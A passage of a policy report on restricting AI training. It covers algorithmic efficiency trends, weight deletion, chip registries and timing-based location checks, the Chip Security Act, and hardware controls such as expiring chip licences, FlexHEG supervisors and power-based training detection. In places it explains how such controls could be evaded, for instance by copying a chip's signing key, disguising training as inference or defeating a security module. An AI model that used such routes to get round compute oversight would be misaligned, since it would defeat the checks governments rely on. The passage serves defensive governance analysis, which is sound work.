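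Barnett cites both rates. The lower one comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, from 2012 to 2023. Scher derived the higher one in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using models from 2023 to 2025 and including post-training. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models that had each reached it with less compute than any before. The weighted average of the slopes was 60× per year, and the median was 16×. For the following year he expected about 20×, well below the figure in the title, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

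Other estimates are mostly lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on one scale, has a central estimate of 6 times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, lead author of the 2024 study, gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The newest estimate, published in October in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), works out at about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. But half of the weight in that estimate is given to the falling cost of running models, so it is only a rough guide to training.

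The table's last column assumes that 16 H100s together perform 10¹⁶ useful operations per second and have enough memory for the model.

| Gain per year | Source | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Time until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Training time on 16 H100s after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Tadepalli | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 years | 20 years |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 12 years |
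| 10× | Epoch AI | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.0 years | 4 months |
| 20× | MIRI, expectation | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.5 years | 2 weeks |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years | 13 hours |

If the compute needed to reach the capability fell by a factor of 10 each year, a network the size of Covenant-72B's could reach it within three years. If it fell by only a factor of 3 each year, the network would still need about eight times as much compute as it has after three years.

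### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates partly measure different things. Scher's measures how little compute a developer needs to match what another has already achieved. Latecomers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and the estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the large model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities using 3 per cent of its training compute.

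If governments halt training before anyone has built the dangerous model, nobody can distil it, so the slower rates are probably the better guide. If they halt it afterwards, the faster rates may apply. Distillation can't fully explain the faster rates, though, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

The data are also thin. Few companies publish their training compute, so one or two models can change the estimated trend a great deal. Newer models may also do well on tests because their developers trained them for those tests. One estimate is that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 16- to 26-fold each year. Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought this figure was reasonable, if slightly high, but that it overstated real progress.

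Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer model designs at different amounts of compute. Runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP may have become only about 20 times more efficient in a decade, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000 times overall. Most of the measured gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with compute. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for frontier models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Ho thinks better training data explain much of the rest.

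### Models that nobody can prove are gone

If a company trains a catastrophically dangerous model and then says it has deleted it, a rival government has no way to check. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A model's weights, the parameters set during training, are a file, and those of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and save versions along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer is best placed to do so.

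He concludes that once such a model exists, everything its developer runs should at least be monitored. Monitoring may come too late if somebody has already taken a copy. His argument is strongest for harms that a single copy could cause, such as help with a biological weapon. Automating AI research would probably take thousands of copies running at once, which would require a data centre that inspectors could find.

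Publishing a model's weights removes even that partial control over where the copies are, because anyone can then download and run the model. The 2025 agreement's designers estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. That estimate compares countries rather than closed and open models, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of some of the strongest open models. If the gap is still about that size, governments would have months between the first dangerous closed model and a downloadable equivalent.

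### Dependence on AI

The more an economy relies on AI, the more voters and companies lose if a government restricts it. Barnett expects the visible losses from restraint to grow as businesses and armed forces adopt AI and as investors pay for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. AI companies will also have more money for lobbying.

Dependence on AI would matter less under the halt Barnett has in mind, because a hospital could keep the model it already uses. The halt would mainly hurt investors and people waiting for improvements, such as a medical advance. Dependence could also produce opposition to AI, for instance if many people lose their jobs to it. Barnett offers no measure of dependence, so this pathway is supported by a plausible argument rather than by a trend like those for compute.

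### Does an invisible deadline justify acting early?

Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can tell where the point of no return is, and governments might recognise it only after passing it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, how to predict a model's abilities before it is built, or how to measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI research by itself.

Not knowing when the point of no return will come is not enough to justify acting now. A government in 2016 could not have known either, and one in 2036 may not know, so the same argument would justify acting immediately in both years. It therefore doesn't help a government decide when to spend the money.

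The chance of losing the ability to restrict AI in a given year changes over time, and governments can estimate it without knowing exactly when control would fail. In 2016 no model was near a dangerous level, so a year's delay added little risk. Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that control fails once it needs less than some unknown amount between 10²⁴ and 10²⁰ FLOP, with each power of ten equally likely. A government that starts now needs three years to build its capacity. If efficiency gains cut the FLOP required by a factor of 3 each year, control will certainly still be possible when the capacity is ready. If they cut it by a factor of 10 each year, there is a 25 per cent chance that control will already have failed, and at a factor of 60 the chance is 83 per cent.

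Early action also has to impose little burden, and Barnett says that the burden of his measures would be relatively small today. That is plausible for reporting rules and research into chip monitoring. But he also suggests that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and require new chips to verify their location in order to work. These measures would restrict people now, so they need a stronger justification than keeping an option open.

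### Is a tool that wears out worth building?

Fast erosion is a reason to build the capacity to restrict AI quickly, but it may also be a reason not to build it. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 60-fold a year, the 10²⁴ limit would stop a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today for only about 13 months, and some chip controls would take longer than that to develop. A government would also be under pressure to use such a short-lived power at once, which defeats the purpose of waiting. The agreement's designers accept part of this objection, writing that even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, any verification short of draconian measures would last only a few years, because ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous.

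A limit that holds for a few years may be enough for some purposes. In Gan's scenario, safety research needed about 17 months to bring the danger down to the permitted level. A limit that holds for 4.2 years would leave more than enough time for that, but one that holds for 13 months would end about four months too early.

A restriction might also slow the erosion. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary by the researchers who compared old and new designs, suggests that growing compute may be driving what looks like algorithmic progress. In an extreme model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better algorithms help only while training compute keeps growing, so a cap on compute eventually stops gains from both. But it also notes that researchers with fixed compute might learn to get more out of small runs, and Epoch AI points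 out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. A cap would probably slow the erosion, but nobody has measured by how much.

Better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips. The most capable models will probably still need large data centres, even when models with last year's capabilities do not, so governments could delay new capabilities after losing control of old ones. Controls on large data centres are therefore useful for slowing development, or for pausing it for a year or two. A halt lasting decades would also need limits on research. The agreement's designers think these limits are possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work, and inspectors could interview them. Barnett concedes that such limits would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research.

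Tadepalli suggests targeting efficiency directly. He models whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more chips or staff, which requires each doubling of research effort to at least double efficiency. His central estimate is only slightly above that level, so in his model, reducing the return on research by about 6 per cent would prevent the acceleration. But the estimate is so uncertain that a regulator could not know whether to cut the return by more than half or not at all. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens, more than all his other inputs combined. Companies hold much of the data, and a government could require them to report it without restricting any model.

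## Registries and location checks for AI chips

A government has to find AI chips before it can restrict AI training. A chip registry would list existing AI chips, their owners and their locations, and location checks would help test whether the list is accurate. In December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring these checks for exported chips, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had announced that some of its customers must accept them.

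### What a registry would record

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, proposed an early version of a chip registry, a directory of chip owners. An article in Asterisk magazine that builds partly on his work describes how a registry could operate. Manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is fairly hard to remove. The registry would record that number with the owner's name, any change of ownership, and when the chip broke or went out of use.

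Suppose a plant in Taiwan makes a chip for Nvidia, and the chip ends up in a data centre in Malaysia. A full record of the chip's history might look like this.

| Step | Entry in the registry | What the regulator could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Identifier, model, plant and date | The plant's output records |
| Assembly | Server maker and the server's serial number | Shipping and customs papers |
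| First sale | Buyer, and whoever controls the buyer | Company records and customer checks |
| Installation | Site, and the date the chip was switched on | Inspection or location check |
| Resale or move | New owner and new site | Separate reports from seller and buyer |
| Failure | Date, and where the broken chip went | The maker's warranty records |
| Disposal | Who destroyed the chip, and when | A witness, or the remains with their number |

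Chips go missing after the first sale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he placed the leak "somewhere down the road", with the customers of Nvidia's customers' customers. A registry that recorded only the first sale would miss those later transfers. If the seller and the buyer both had to report every transfer, a smuggler would need two matching false reports.

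An owner can easily smuggle a working chip by reporting it as failed or scrapped and then selling it. The regulator would therefore want chips reported as failed or scrapped to be returned, or at least the part of each chip that carries its identifying number.

### Who would keep the record, and how inspectors would test it

Asterisk considers a government agency the most plausible keeper of a chip registry, with an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog as alternatives. A US agency could support restrictions inside the United States, but China would be unlikely to accept its figures as proof that American companies had stopped training, so a worldwide halt would need a record that both countries could check. An industry association would get the data most easily because its members already have it, but they also make money from every chip they sell.

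Whoever keeps the registry, its entries are unverified until someone visits the sites. Instead of checking every chip, inspectors can choose serial numbers at random from a site's list and ask to see those chips. If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing, or 1,000 at a site with 100,000, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 100 are missing, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips to raise it back to 95 per cent.

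This method finds registered chips that have left the site. To find unregistered chips, inspectors have to pick machines on the floor and look up their numbers in the registry. They also need to see the whole floor.

Nvidia's experience with Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, shows how hard it can be to check where chips are. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate that computers with Nvidia chips often sit in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. When Nvidia checked on its shipments, it got the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips. The Justice Department is investigating.

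The inspection raised a suspicion and ended a business relationship, but it did not establish where the chips were. A seller can refuse to sell more, but only a government with a legal right of entry can open the equipment to check. In Malaysia or Singapore, that means the local government.

### Locating a chip by its response time

A location check works by timing a chip's response. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is unpredictable.

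Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to reach the chip and return, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most about 100 km between the chip and the server. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because real cables take detours and the chip needs time to compute its signature.

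The owner can add delay but can't remove it. A chip can therefore pretend to be farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. If the answer comes back in 10, the chip that signed it is not in Shenzhen. (Radio signals through air travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator who worries about an evader with a private radio link should draw the circle at 1,500 km instead of 1,000.)

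Servers in different places give different circles, and the chip has to be where they overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, uses a figure of about 50 miles. A signal takes a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back, and ordinary network delays can easily exceed that, so precise checks need a trusted server close to the chips.

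Location checks are accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but they can't reliably distinguish one data centre from its neighbour, or a chip in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. They also can't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents computing time in Malaysia over the internet, the chip's location still matches the registry.

The proof also depends on the key staying secret. Someone who copied the key out of a smuggled chip could put it in a computer in Singapore, which could then answer in the chip's place. Voltgrid News reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

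A chip can't respond to a location check if it is boxed up, broken, or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security. A regulator can't distinguish these chips from one in a smuggler's warehouse without sending someone to look. Location checks therefore save inspectors from visiting only the chips that respond, and they need a rule for how long a chip can go without responding before someone visits.

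The technique has advanced since July 2025, when Barnett and colleagues found no working prototype. In May 2026, Dorsey wrote in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers had demonstrated timing checks on Nvidia's H100.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Congress has since considered several versions. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version would give exporters 180 days to equip covered chips with location verification. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if someone diverted a chip, tampered with it or moved it from the place named in the licence. A text that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August allows the department up to a year. After that, nobody could export a covered chip, or transfer it within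 a foreign country, unless it had a mechanism that permits location verification.

The bill does not specify a method. A company could comply through facility inspections, its own attestations or timing signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This makes compliance possible for data centres that are cut off from the internet. But the Act's value for a later restriction depends on which methods the Commerce Department accepts, because a signed statement that chips are still in Malaysia is much weaker evidence than a timing signal from the chips.

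Supporters and opponents have argued a good deal about kill switches, features that let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which promotes the bill, claims that the bill forbids them. But the clause it quotes provides only that the Act "may not be construed as requiring" mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, such as kill switches and geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. The Commerce Department therefore could not use the Act to order a kill switch, but a manufacturer could still build one, and Congress could require one in another law. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, already plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate.

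The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a log of its progress. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which added urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

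On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act. This was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so the bill will probably become law. As of 4 December it had not yet passed into law and congressional leaders had not released the final text, so the one-year deadline and the kill-switch clause could still change. If the deadline survives, exporters could ship chips without location checks until about the end of 2027.

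### What Nvidia says and what it offers

Nvidia has consistently opposed kill switches. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

Nvidia's position on location checks has changed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course do it, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. The company already had a product that does something similar.

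That product is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in December 2025 as optional software for managing data centres. It uses data reported by the servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips to rent them out. The operators can then verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

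Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, they would make up less than 2 per cent of Epoch AI's total for the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and companies have installed many more chips since. Nvidia has not published a start date for the requirement or said what will happen to operators who refuse. It says signed location reports work only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

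Some security specialists object to location checks altogether. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the software would use existing secure channels, could not change what a chip does, and would be transparent and under the owner's control. The reply is persuasive about hackers, since software that only answers a timing signal is a much smaller target than a remote off switch. But the owner may be the smuggler, so the more control the owner has over the software, the more the check depends on the key in the hardware, which the owner can't easily reach.

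### Checking the customer

Location checks don't detect when someone rents chips remotely, so regulators also want to know who the customer is. Banks have to verify their clients' identities, and Asterisk suggests the same requirement for data centres whose customers train large models. This requirement could begin immediately because it needs no new technology.

The United States has introduced such duties piecemeal. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring buyers in China of H200-class chips to screen their own customers, as a condition of the sales licence, so that barred users cannot reach the chips remotely. In November it added a rule for rented chips, under which overseas data centres need a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before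 Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800 points on the scale that US export rules use, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, far above the 16 in MIRI's draft agreement. The November rule aims to keep large amounts of computing power from Chinese companies, and it would do little to help a regulator find small but dangerous clusters.

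Nvidia reportedly goes further than the government by asking neoclouds for lists of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. If so, Nvidia now has much of the information that a public registry would need. A government could demand these lists in an emergency if it had the legal power to do so and Nvidia had kept them up to date.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

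Supporters of the Chip Security Act most often cite the figure of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* gives this chip count without a range, though nobody can measure a secret trade that precisely. The implied price of $36,000 to $50,000 per chip is at least plausible, since an H100 cost about $31,000 through normal channels in 2025.

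Criminal cases suggest a similar scale. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At the same prices, that would be 50,000 to 70,000 chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, has said he worries that the smuggling his staff catch is "just the tip of the iceberg".

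If the estimate is about right, one year of smuggling moved enough chips to train a frontier model. But smuggled chips go to many buyers, and anyone who gathered them in one building would need a power supply that is hard to hide. Smuggling is a more serious problem for a long halt, in which small clusters matter, than for a short slowdown of the largest companies.

### What the Act would leave out

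The Chip Security Act deals with exports, so it would not register any of the chips in American data centres. A US government preparing to restrict its own AI industry could ask the companies that own those chips to report them, but it would need a second law to require them to.

Location checks are harder to apply to chips that are already abroad. Their owners could install location software, which developers have demonstrated on H100s, but smugglers would not. The software would still be useful because honest owners would install it, shortening the list of chips that inspectors have to worry about.

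No American rule covers the chips that China makes for itself. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, but its text is undated and argues for China's dependence on Western chips, so current output may well be higher. These chips are slower than Nvidia's best, but a worldwide registry that left out a few years of production at that rate would have a large gap. Only the Chinese government could register them, and other governments would want to send inspectors to China's plants. But Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against equipping its chips with tracking features, according to Vietnam Star.

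Military data centres will probably stay closed to inspectors, but a registry can still put an upper limit on the number of chips the military has. If it records every chip that leaves the plants and every chip in civilian hands, the military can have at most the difference between the two totals. This limit is useful only if it is small, and every smuggled or unrecorded chip raises it.

Companies want to keep the number and location of their chips secret because rivals could use this information to work out how large a model they could train next. A central list would also be a target for spies. The bill's supporters answer that companies would hold the location data themselves and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects privacy but makes the data less useful as standby capacity, because a government that wanted to act quickly would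 first have to collect the data from each company. One compromise is for companies to file a digital fingerprint of their records every few months. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if the government later demands the records, it can use the fingerprint to check whether anyone has altered them. Optimists and pessimists about AI disagree about whether even this amounts to surveillance, as part of a wider dispute.

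### Why a late start leaves a blind spot

A registry can record new chips as they leave the plant, but chips already sold can't be recorded that way. Plant operators know how many chips they made, and Nvidia knows its first buyers. Later owners are harder to trace because resellers may have kept no records and some of the companies involved may no longer exist. An amnesty would bring in owners who had been careless, but not those with something to hide.

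If a regulator subtracted the chips it had found from the number the plants produced, the difference would include every chip that burned out or was scrapped before anyone was recording disposals. If 300,000 chips were missing, the regulator could not tell whether they had been thrown away or were in a hidden data centre.

Some untracked chips fail each year, but better algorithms make the remaining ones more useful. Suppose 140,000 chips a year go untracked, as in the 2024 estimate, and a government starts its registry three years later than it could have. It then has 420,000 more chips to find. If a tenth of them fail each year, about 248,000 still work five years after the registry opens, which is still more than a frontier model needs by Barnett's figures. Over those five years, even at the slower rate of threefold a year, algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability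 by a factor of 243. The number of working untracked chips has fallen by 41 per cent, but for reaching that capability, they are equivalent to about 140 times the compute they provided when the registry opened.

A halt that also slowed algorithmic research would reduce that factor, and many of the missing chips would be scattered or idle. Still, the two trends are so unequal that waiting for old hardware to wear out would not solve the problem. As the cheapest remedy, governments could order chipmakers, server makers and large resellers, even before a registry exists, to preserve the serial numbers they have handled and the names of the buyers. The companies already have most of this information, and no later inspection can recover it once they delete it.

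## Hardware that could check or stop AI work later

A chip registry can show where AI chips are, but not what they are computing, and it can't stop them. The emergency controls in use in late 2026 belong to companies and act on software. OpenAI rebuilt its controls after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI monitor reads the reasoning of OpenAI's agents and alerts staff, who have to pause the suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A government that wanted to stop OpenAI itself would need equipment that the company does not control.

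### Chips that need a renewable licence

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* that AI chips should work only with an unexpired licence. Every high-performance data-centre chip would have a security module, a small protected circuit. The module would check that the chip's built-in software was genuine and up to date, and that the chip had a valid licence, a digitally signed message allowing that particular chip to run for a limited time. If either check failed, the module would block the rest of the chip from running. The manufacturer or a regulator would hold the signing key and issue a new licence before the old one expired.

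The key holder stops a chip by declining to renew its licence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* why a remote off switch has to work this way. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop, but can't forge the signature needed to renew the licence.

A licence can also cover an amount of computing instead of a period of time. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* suggests small allowances, so that a model soon stops unless a regulator keeps extending its permission. It claims that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version. CNAS agrees that much of the technology is already in use, for instance in iPhones, which block unauthorised software. But commercial versions rarely have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

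The owner of a licensed chip might defeat the module and keep using the chip after the licence lapses, perhaps without the key holder noticing. The licensing service might also break down and stop honest customers' chips.

In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict who could run an AI model, according to a news report that Fist (2024) quotes. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make such modules secure enough for AI chips. Replacing enough of the older chips could take about four more years. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of security blocks into each chip, each checking the authorisation separately, so that an attacker could not get around the check by defeating a single part. In September 2026 Axios still described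 the licensed chip as a proposal.

### A supervisor in a sealed box

The CNAS module mainly controls whether a chip may run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would also let others check what the chip has done. Petrie and colleagues describe FlexHEG in detail, and Al Ramiah and colleagues use it as the supervisor processor in their pause-button design.

Engineers would seal the AI chip, its memory and a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through the second processor, which would record the work and sign statements about it. Thousands of these processors could combine their records into a single statement, for example that a company trained a model with less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number. They could also show that a company had not trained a forbidden model, if the recorded jobs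 used the data centre's full capacity and so left no room for a hidden job.

The enclosure would erase the secret key that signs the statements if someone tried to open it. It could also destroy the chip by burning out microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this self-destruct system separate from the supervisor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The supervisor can also enforce rules, though this is optional. It might refuse any training run above a compute limit, or stop training when a model scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities. The power to set the rules could belong to the chip's owner, one government or a group of governments that must agree. To keep the rules current, the supervisor would block the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months. Petrie and colleagues also suggest permanently allowing a minimum set of uses, such as running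 approved models, so that a hospital could keep its AI system even if the rules expired. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in that set later.

A compromised supervisor would be worse than none, because a rival government would believe the false statements it signed. Even an intact supervisor can't detect a user's intent. For example, a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

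FlexHEG is still a design, and specialists disagree about whether anyone can build it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates for hardware that rival states could trust, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that tighter security on the AI chip itself may delay or change the commercial product, and suggests putting the verification equipment in separate hardware.

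### Telling training from inference

Barnett wants to preserve the option of a halt that would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would need to tell inference from training. Chips draw power differently for each, and inspectors can measure this from outside.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026) tested the idea on one Nvidia H200. The researchers clipped a current probe to the chip's power supply and took 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tried four methods of disguising training as inference. After they strengthened the detector, it detected at least 99 per cent of the training disguised by three of the four methods.

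A cheaper method uses readings that the chips already produce. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a detector trained on more than 100 hours of such readings, including readings from 59 training jobs disguised as something else. But a chip's owner could falsify these readings, which is the main reason for using an outside probe.

False alarms may be harder to deal with than disguises. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three detectors on five kinds of non-training work with a similar rhythm, and all five scored as training. If 3 per cent of honest inference readings looked like training, a data centre that took one reading from each of 100,000 chips would get 3,000 false alarms. Repeating the measurement would not help if the detector misread the same job every time.

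Inspectors could follow up an alarm by rerunning a small random sample of the work the company had declared and comparing the results. IFP also suggests a trusted AI inspector that would read a company's secret records, report only whether the company had kept an agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Power monitoring doesn't require anyone to hold a signing key. It gives a government grounds to act, but the government would need some other way to stop the work.

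### Disconnecting the chips

The simplest way to stop AI work is to cut the power. Barnett describes this as a last resort for states that do not trust the monitoring. Each state would switch off or physically disconnect its AI chips and let inspectors from the rival state confirm it.

Unplugging racks requires no new chip design. Inspectors can see that a rack is unplugged, and if they stay on site, they can see when someone plugs it back in. The method fails if the state has other chips that the inspectors don't know about, so it depends on the registry. Its main drawback is that it stops inference as well as training. IFP warns that without better verification technology, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

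### Buterin's weekly signatures

In *d/acc* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, prefers to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the capability to cut worldwide computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

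Each industrial AI machine would contain a trusted chip that required weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, for the machine to keep running. Any one of the bodies could cause a pause by withholding its signature. Because the same signatures would work for every machine, nobody could exempt an army or a favoured company from a pause, or stop one reckless developer without stopping everyone else. Consumer computers would be exempt.

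Buterin's figures for size and duration are reasonably consistent. A cut of 90 to 99 per cent leaves a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power. If algorithms became ten times as efficient each year, developers would make up for the loss in one to two years. If efficiency tripled each year, they would need two to four years. Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, since what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

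Such hardware would take a long time to become useful, however. If only new machines carry the trusted chip and the world's AI computing power doubles every year, those machines would provide 90 per cent of that power after 3.3 years and 99 per cent after 6.6, not counting the time needed to design the chip. A pause would also stop every equipped machine, including those that only serve existing models. Buterin writes that just having the capability would do developers little harm, which is probably true as long as the signatures arrive on time.

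### Why it is hard to leave a control switched off

CNAS wrote that these features "need not be used immediately" once the most powerful chips have them. But chips spend years in their owners' buildings. If a control is off and never has to respond, the owner can disable it without changing how the chip behaves, and the government would find out only when it tried to use the control.

Barnett wants his proposed location checks to be always on and to resist tampering, because a check that the owner can switch off can't show that the chip has stayed out of forbidden places. He is right, but if a chip works only while it passes such a check, the control is already active rather than dormant.

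One compromise is to give every chip a working lock but approve all its requests for permission until a government decides otherwise. The CNAS licence and FlexHEG could both work like this. The requests alone would do little to show that the locks still worked, because an owner could break a chip's lock and keep sending requests. Each chip would also have to sign a statement that its lock was intact, using a key that tampering destroys. In Buterin's scheme, all machines would receive the same public signatures and would not need to report back, so it relies on random inspections to find broken locks.

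The length of each licence determines how quickly a government could act. A data centre performing 10²⁰ operations per second reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours, so even with weekly licences, a large company could finish a forbidden training run after the government refused to renew its licence. The government could issue shorter licences when it became worried, but each chip's existing licence would remain valid until it expired. Very short licences would make every user depend on the licensing service working without interruption.

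### The case against a remote stop

The Chip Security Act would not require kill switches, which Nvidia opposes because hackers could use them too. Licences that expire would avoid part of this problem, because there would be no stop message for hackers to forge. But hackers could still attack the licensing service, steal the signing key or find a flaw in the security module. Every chip would contain the same module, so one flaw could affect hospitals, banks and armed forces at once.

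Foreign buyers also worry that the government holding the key could legally use it against them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks several countries would have to audit the hardware and software to rule out backdoors. Auditing the design alone would not be enough. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique adequately protects a chip from tampering during design and manufacture.

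These objections are strong against a control that can stop every chip at short notice, but much weaker against a power meter outside the chip, which can't switch anything off, or a FlexHEG supervisor that only verifies.

To address the fear of abuse, Petrie and colleagues propose splitting the key so that several governments have to sign each licence. How much this helps depends on how many signatures the chip requires. The table assumes that licences last one week and that there are three signers, each of which independently fails to sign in one week out of a thousand.

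| Signatures required | Signers who must refuse to stop the chips | Stolen keys needed to keep chips running if all refuse | Chance of an accidental stop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3 | 1 | About 1 in 19 million |
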